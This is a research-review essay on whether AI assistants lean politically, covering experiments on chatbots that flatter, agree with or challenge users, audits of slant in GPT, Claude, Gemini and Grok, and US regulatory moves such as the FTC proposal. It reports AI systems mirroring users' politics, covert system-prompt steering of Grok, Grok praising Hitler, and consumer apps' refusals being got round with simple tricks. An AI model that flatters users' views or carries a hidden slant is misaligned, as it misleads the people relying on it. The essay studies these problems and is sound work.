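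This one-sided advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected people to move further apart. People probably converged because the AI also gave them useful information and they had learned to allow for its flattery. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. This is the best evidence so far that users can discount a bias, although the bias here was towards the user rather than a party.

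The researchers also tested a version that flattered people more. It reduced division between them less, but did not increase it compared with having no conversation. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. People may like an assistant to agree with them only up to a point.

The study by Stray and colleagues also found some demand for balance, but approval of the models' answers fell when the question was politically charged. People who ask such questions are probably the most likely customers for a partisan assistant, so average approval may overstate how well a neutral assistant would satisfy them.

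### Chatbots that confirm or upset expectations

A partisan assistant may change how its users feel about the other party even if it doesn't change their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each participant chose a political issue, explained their position, and then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

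The researchers asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards each party, from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other. The table compares three versions of the chatbot with the fourth, which belonged to the participant's party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in satisfaction (five-point scale) |
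|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.71 |

A chatbot from the opposing party that unexpectedly agreed did most to reduce the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, mainly by making them warmer towards the other party. It also reduced how far apart people thought the parties were on the issue by 9.6 points out of 100. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced the gap mostly by making people cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly an improvement. The result for an opposing-party chatbot that disagreed disappeared when the researchers counted only people who correctly understood the chatbot's position.

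People liked best the chatbot that was from their own party and agreed with them, which is the version a partisan company would have most reason to sell. The experiment does not show that this chatbot made anyone more hostile, because there was no control group that went without a conversation. The chatbot also made people's own positions no more extreme than the other versions did. In a follow-up with 1,627 of the participants at least four weeks later, almost all the differences had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

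A partisan builder could make some use of this by training an assistant to admit where its party's supporters disagree among themselves. The satisfaction scores suggest that many users would not appreciate such an assistant.

### Meeting the other side through a chatbot

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 Americans in total. They told chatbots to answer as a typical member of the opposing party, and in most of the studies they told participants to find out what that party thought.

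The first, with 608 people, measured how much partisans dislike such conversations. Participants chose between talking to an opponent about immigration for three minutes and spending some time thinking about their own death. On average, they found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot.

In the second study, 500 people talked for ten minutes with a chatbot about the other party's views on the environment. Their estimates of those views became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the party rose by 4.3 points out of 100. This study had no control group. The third study did, and its 679 participants were all Democrats. Those who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had debated a chatbot about cats and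 dogs or played Space Invaders.

The conversations also had a small effect on behaviour. In the fourth study, which had 1,069 participants, 67% of people who had spent five minutes with the other side's chatbot chose to talk to a real opponent instead of contemplating death, compared with 61% of a control group. The fifth study followed 1,104 Democrats for a week. Warmth rose by 9.75 points right after the conversation, but a week later the difference was about one point and no longer statistically significant.

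People learned something from the chatbots even though the chatbots were inaccurate. The Republican chatbot expressed less support for green consumption than real Republicans do, but Democrats' guesses about Republicans' views had been even less accurate. A cruder caricature, such as Gab's Far-Left Helen, might make people's guesses less accurate.

These experiments offer less support for partisan assistants than they seem to. The chatbots were general OpenAI models with a short system prompt, so any central assistant that can adopt a perspective when a user asks could do the same. Their task was to explain a party to its opponents, whereas a party's own assistant would mostly talk to supporters. It might also be less polite about the other side, as the role-playing models in Korver and colleagues' audit were.

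### Which arrangement exposes people to which effect

Chatbots that argued against people's existing views shifted opinions the most. A market of openly partisan assistants would produce relatively few such conversations, because most people would choose an assistant from their own side. A central assistant has users of every political persuasion, so if its owner or a government secretly made it take a side, it would be arguing with millions of people who disagreed. This strengthens the case for alternatives and for outside checks on the large assistants.

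Critics worry mainly that assistants that share their users' politics might entrench those users' opinions, but the experiments show little of that so far. There is better evidence that people will believe an assistant's factual errors. A partisan assistant that is careful with facts would therefore mislead people less than an even-handed one that makes many mistakes.

People with a choice of partisan assistants could use one from the other side whenever they liked, but He and colleagues' results suggest that most liberals, at least, would not. They would then miss any benefit of contact with the other side. This favours an assistant that presents both sides itself.

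### Short experiments and years of use

All these findings come from conversations that lasted minutes, mostly with people who were paid to take part. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher who was not involved in the *Nature* and *Science* studies, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside an experiment it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". In 391 of Aldahoul and colleagues' conversations, paid participants let the three minutes run out without typing anything.

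Long use could make the effects larger or smaller. Most of them faded within a week or a month, but someone who talks to the same assistant every day would keep renewing them. That person might also come to trust the assistant more, or learn to recognise its habits and discount them. For comparison, Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Fox News is a closer parallel to a partisan assistant than a six-minute chat is, because viewers chose the channel and watched it for years, although they couldn't ask it questions or get help with homework from it.

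A better experiment would run for at least several months. Researchers would give each volunteer in one group an assistant that shared their politics, opposed their politics or aimed for balance. A second group would choose among the three and could switch at any time. All three assistants would be equally good at everyday tasks, and researchers would test both groups' knowledge of disputed facts as well as their opinions. Comparing the groups would show whether people who choose a partisan assistant respond to it differently from people who are given one.

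## Whether the large assistants are neutral in practice

People who avoid partisan chatbots mostly use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. Partisan derivatives should therefore be compared with how these assistants actually behave, which may differ from what their developers promise. Four tests from 2026 differ widely on how far the large assistants lean, mainly because the testers let the models answer in different ways.

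### Answers in thirty words

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind the main chatbots. Schaul used the companies' developer interfaces (APIs), which give programmers a model without the consumer app, and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each reply contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the newspaper asked every question five times and had an AI model sort the replies. The AI model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

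OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often. Even Gab's Arya made a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

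OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided replies. Anthropic objected that few people use Claude this way and that the model normally has more room for context. The word limit probably made the replies less balanced, but Gemini had the same limit, so the limit can't explain why OpenAI's model did so much worse. Gemini's habit also has a drawback, as it was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory for its resources.

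### Naming one candidate

The most dramatic result came in October 2026 from Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. TechCrunch reported the study, and Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report. The researchers asked two models, through their developer interfaces, whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. They told the models to give one name and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

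Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed less than 10% of the time. Both often chose candidates who were unlikely to win. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

Both models could search the web. GPT was more likely to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok was more likely to search for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers.

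Parikh later repeated 30 of the races with search turned off. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them, chose one Republican and declined to answer the other five. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's comes from the terms it searches for and the sources it finds. Thirty races is a small sample, but the difference between the models is too large to be chance. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read. If those tokens included instructions about politics or search, Grok's developer, xAI, could reverse the result without retraining the model.

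OpenAI replied that the study had tested a developer interface with a prompt that explicitly required a recommendation, and that this was not how people experience ChatGPT. Both consumer apps did refuse to choose in the study, although Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple tricks. The objection is a good one for ordinary voters, but it is weaker for people who use other companies' products built on the same interface, since those products won't necessarily refuse as ChatGPT did.

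### The same question from different users

A neutral assistant should also treat users of different politics alike. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk. Each then asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza, and pressed twice for a direct answer.

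Timoneda calls a system's pattern of responses its speech regime and writes it as

π(*e*, *s*, τ | *u*, *t*)

Here *u* is the user's political identity as the system infers it, *t* is the topic, *e* is whether the system takes a position, *s* is which position it takes, and τ is what it conveys without stating a position, such as through the wording of a refusal. When the user's politics make no difference, π(*e*, *s*, τ | *u*, *t*) equals π(*e*, *s*, τ | *t*) for every *u*. This condition is close to what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, but it also covers who gets an answer at all.

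On abortion, the four systems that Timoneda describes in most detail behaved quite differently:

| System | Response to users' politics |
|---|---|
| GPT | Took a position and moved it towards each user's own |
| Gemma (Google) | Took no position with anyone |
| Claude | Took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without moving towards their views |
| Grok | Moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

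Every system agreed with users' opinions about pizza, so those that hold back on abortion do so because of how their developers trained or instructed them. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept their positions regardless of who asked. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, so Gemma's "refusals" may include the balanced answers that advocates of neutrality want. Gemma is also an open-weight model and may not behave like the Gemini app. The result for GPT is more troubling, because a central assistant is supposed to avoid mirroring each user.

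### ChatGPT with its memory on

The best evidence from real accounts, rather than scripted users, is the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. It sent each question twice with personalisation on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced them.

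ChatGPT's answer can vary each time it is asked the same question, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. They took the average gap between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the average gap between answers given under the same setting. Suppose the two answers with memory score +1 and +1.5, and the two without score 0 and +0.5. The four gaps between settings average 1.0, and the gap within each setting is 0.5, so the memory effect is 0.5.

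The real effect was far smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale). On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. Most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed.

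A small average shift can include some large individual ones. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. When an Ohio Republican's account asked what the candidates would do about the price of medicines, the judges scored the reply −1.5 without memory, but 0 once ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations. Moving towards the user's side made this answer more balanced because it had leaned Democratic with memory off.

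The audit may understate personalisation. ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves, while ordinary users often reveal their politics in how they word a question. How much this matters depends on how many people ask such questions. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%.

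### Why forced choices and open answers differ

OpenAI's models took part in all four tests:

| Test | How the model could answer | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul's questions | In up to 30 words | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers |
| Convovo's midterm races | With one candidate's name | The Democrat in 97% of answers |
| Timoneda's scripted users | Freely, but under pressure for a direct answer | Moved towards each user on abortion |
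| Algorithms+Elections Project's field audit | Freely, in the user's own account | Memory shifted slant by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale |

A forced choice hides how strong a preference is. A model that rated the Democrat 51 out of 100 and the Republican 49 in every race would pick the Democrat every time, and so would a model that rated them 90 and 10. A judge rating the two models' free answers would find the first almost neutral and the second badly slanted. GPT's 97% therefore shows that its preference is consistent, but not that it is strong.

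Open answers can hide a model's preference, just as forced choices can inflate one. Parikh points out that a model may describe two candidates fairly and still lean when a user asks which election issue matters most. Pressing a model for an answer can reveal some of these hidden preferences, and Timoneda's users pressed twice. They had also just revealed their politics in the same conversation, whereas ChatGPT in the Princeton audit had only its memory of earlier conversations. That probably explains much of why mirroring was strong in Timoneda's test and the shift was faint in the Princeton audit.

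Results also depend on the subject of the forced choice. Timoneda cites research by Barmettler (2026) in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A questionnaire of slogans, or a choice between two American parties, may bring out a bias that a detailed proposal does not.

The Princeton audit is the best guide of the four for someone who asks ChatGPT an ordinary question. The forced-choice test is more useful to a developer who wants to know what is in a model's weights before building on it.

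### How xAI has changed Grok

Grok is the large assistant whose politics have changed most visibly. An opinion piece in The New Republic (2026) recounts several episodes from 2025. Grok's system prompt was edited to stop it from naming Elon Musk as a top spreader of misinformation. In May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in reply to questions about baseball. In July, after xAI rewrote the prompt to encourage politically incorrect answers, Grok praised Hitler for much of a day. Days later, TechCrunch found that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

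Grok also stands out in more systematic tests. Of the seven chatbots Brookings tested, it was the only one that had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. Timoneda found that Grok 3 moved towards both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservative ones. A tester who calculated only an average position would have missed this change.

These changes have not made Grok consistently conservative. Grok 4.3's short answers in Schaul's test still leaned left more often than right, and Grok 4.7 favored Republicans only with web search. The Decoder suggests that Grok probably learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. If so, xAI has to deal with inherited political leanings, as the makers of partisan derivatives do.

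Outsiders can also influence an assistant that relies on search. The New Republic mentions a consultant's guide to shaping what chatbots say about a candidate. A campaign that learns which sites Grok prefers could write for those sites.

### The purchasing order and the Missouri inquiry

Grok's owner changed it voluntarily, but other companies have faced pressure from officials. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and work as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order makes an exception for partisan judgments that a user's prompt asks for or that the user can readily see. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and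 to ask vendors for documents about their models, such as acceptable use policies.

As the order is written, a company could sell the government a model with a slant as long as it disclosed the slant. Critics worry more about how officials will use the order than about its wording. The New Republic cites the Brennan Center's argument that such a vague standard acts as a constant threat, because companies would rather over-comply than risk violating it. The magazine adds that xAI got the cheapest deal in the government's AI purchasing programme a couple of months after Grok had praised Hitler.

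Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, objected when several chatbots that were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism put Trump last. According to Platformer, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, calling this "a straightforward historical question" and suggesting that the companies were deceiving consumers. He also demanded all their documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input, which could cover almost everything about how they train their models.

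Such rankings depend on what counts as antisemitism and how much weight each act deserves, so Bailey had no accurate answer to enforce. Two experts on free speech told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. In 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled unanimously that a New York regulator could not punish the National Rifle Association's political speech by pressuring insurers. One of the experts, Evelyn Douek of Stanford, thought this legal protection might not help much if companies preferred to appease politicians. Bailey had not sent a letter to xAI, whose chatbot had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler".

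### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

A year later, the federal government took up the idea that a slanted chatbot deceives its customers. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair or deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI systems with "undisclosed ideological objectives". The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal in response to an executive order of December 2025 (FTC, 2026).

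The argument is that consumers rely on AI companies' advertising, which promotes their products as tools that try to give the best answer they can. If a company deliberately makes its model put another aim ahead of accuracy and doesn't tell users, it misleads them about something that affects their decisions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes don't count as misleading users, because they come from a model's technical limits. The FTC's example of misleading conduct is a company that trains its model to correct what the developers consider "historical injustices" in a factual answer.

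Colorado's AI law is the proposal's other main target. The FTC thinks a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push companies to distort accurate output, and it would not accept complying with the state law as a defence. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that companies could therefore face trouble for training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

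According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the biggest gap in the proposal is that it never defines where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. The proposal is also poorly suited to political questions. "Most political questions don't have that feature, where we know what's true," the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall told Schaul.

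Groups that often disagree with each other opposed the FTC's AI policy proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, opposed the proposal in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), and its lawyer Zac Morgan warned of a "Federal Truth Commission".

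Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that the FTC could punish a company because its model included information about slavery. That overstates the FTC's text, which gives the example of replacing a correct answer with an incorrect one. But the text doesn't clearly define steering, so a cautious company might avoid the subject of slavery anyway.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for public comment until 31 July and has no effective date in the Federal Register. Free Press was still calling it a proposal after a related FTC announcement in August, and there is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026. Even a final statement would create no new legal duties, because it would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

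### Does the centre bend to whoever governs?

Critics of central neutrality point to Meta, which ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 after years of complaints about bias on social media. The New Republic expects AI companies to give in the same way. Timoneda adds that whoever controls a system's alignment can change its political speech without notice, and that no outside body checks it.

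Tests mostly don't show that Washington has already pushed the large assistants to the right. Brookings found no significant change in any chatbot except Grok, and 11 months after the purchasing order, Schaul still found that most models leaned left. Both used general political questions, though, and a nervous company would be more likely to soften what its model writes about the president. Researchers could check for this by asking every new release questions like the one about antisemitism and publishing the differences.

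Defenders of central assistants reply that a few public systems are easy to measure and that developers can correct problems found in testing. Gemini's results show that a balanced short answer is possible. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall and colleagues also found that when a model was told to be neutral, users thought its answers were less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them. So developers have a method and a commercial reason to use it. Hall told Schaul he was surprised that the other models had not caught up with Gemini.

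Developers also have to accept that something is wrong before they will correct it, and OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings. Outsiders can contest such a response only if they can test the product people use. The Princeton team did this with volunteers and a browser extension, which is slower than using a developer interface but produces results that are much harder for a company to dismiss.

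Defenders also cite the differences between developers as evidence that no single slant dominates. Grok and GPT did give voters different advice, but that makes them more like the diverse press LeCun describes than like neutral central assistants. His condition that people can choose knowingly is also not met, because OpenAI describes ChatGPT as objective and xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking", so neither tells users which way its model tends to lean.

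### What a disclosure rule would mean for partisan assistants

A rule along the FTC's lines would allow openly partisan assistants. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by being truthful about its model's aims. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the standard as demanding. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later appears only in the fine print probably would not be either. The further an assistant departs from what people expect of AI, the more visible and lasting the notice must be.

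This proposal should suit a builder like Spirit of Satoshi, which already declares its model's libertarian bias. Anyone who offered the model in an app would have to move that statement from the documentation to the chat screen. In return, they could let the app argue for one side with little risk of a deception claim. The proposal concerns companies that market AI systems, so it might not apply to a hobbyist who uploads a free derivative. The duty would then fall on whoever turned the derivative into a product.

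Developers who market a slanted product as plain truth, as the makers of Enoch and Truth Search do, would face a greater risk of enforcement. An even-handed regulator would examine both products and Grok. Frankfurt Kurnit doubts that the FTC will be independent enough to do this, because the president can now remove its commissioners at will and they are likely to follow his priorities. A later administration could apply the same rule mainly to Gab.

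Labelling Arya "conservative" would not disclose the falsehoods in its instructions. To meet the FTC's standard, Gab would presumably have to state above the chat box that Arya puts its politics ahead of accuracy. Few builders would want to display that statement, so the rule would give them a reason to limit their partisanship to questions of value.

The rule is weak because it covers only deliberate slants. OpenAI's models may have picked up their lean from their training text, as Abeja's model picked up Beijing's line from Qwen, and neither company would have to disclose it. Users would see a permanent warning on an openly socialist assistant but none on ChatGPT, and could easily conclude that ChatGPT is neutral. Publishing independent test results for every widely used assistant, much like the political nutrition label that Fisher and colleagues suggest, would inform people about both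 deliberate and unintended slants.
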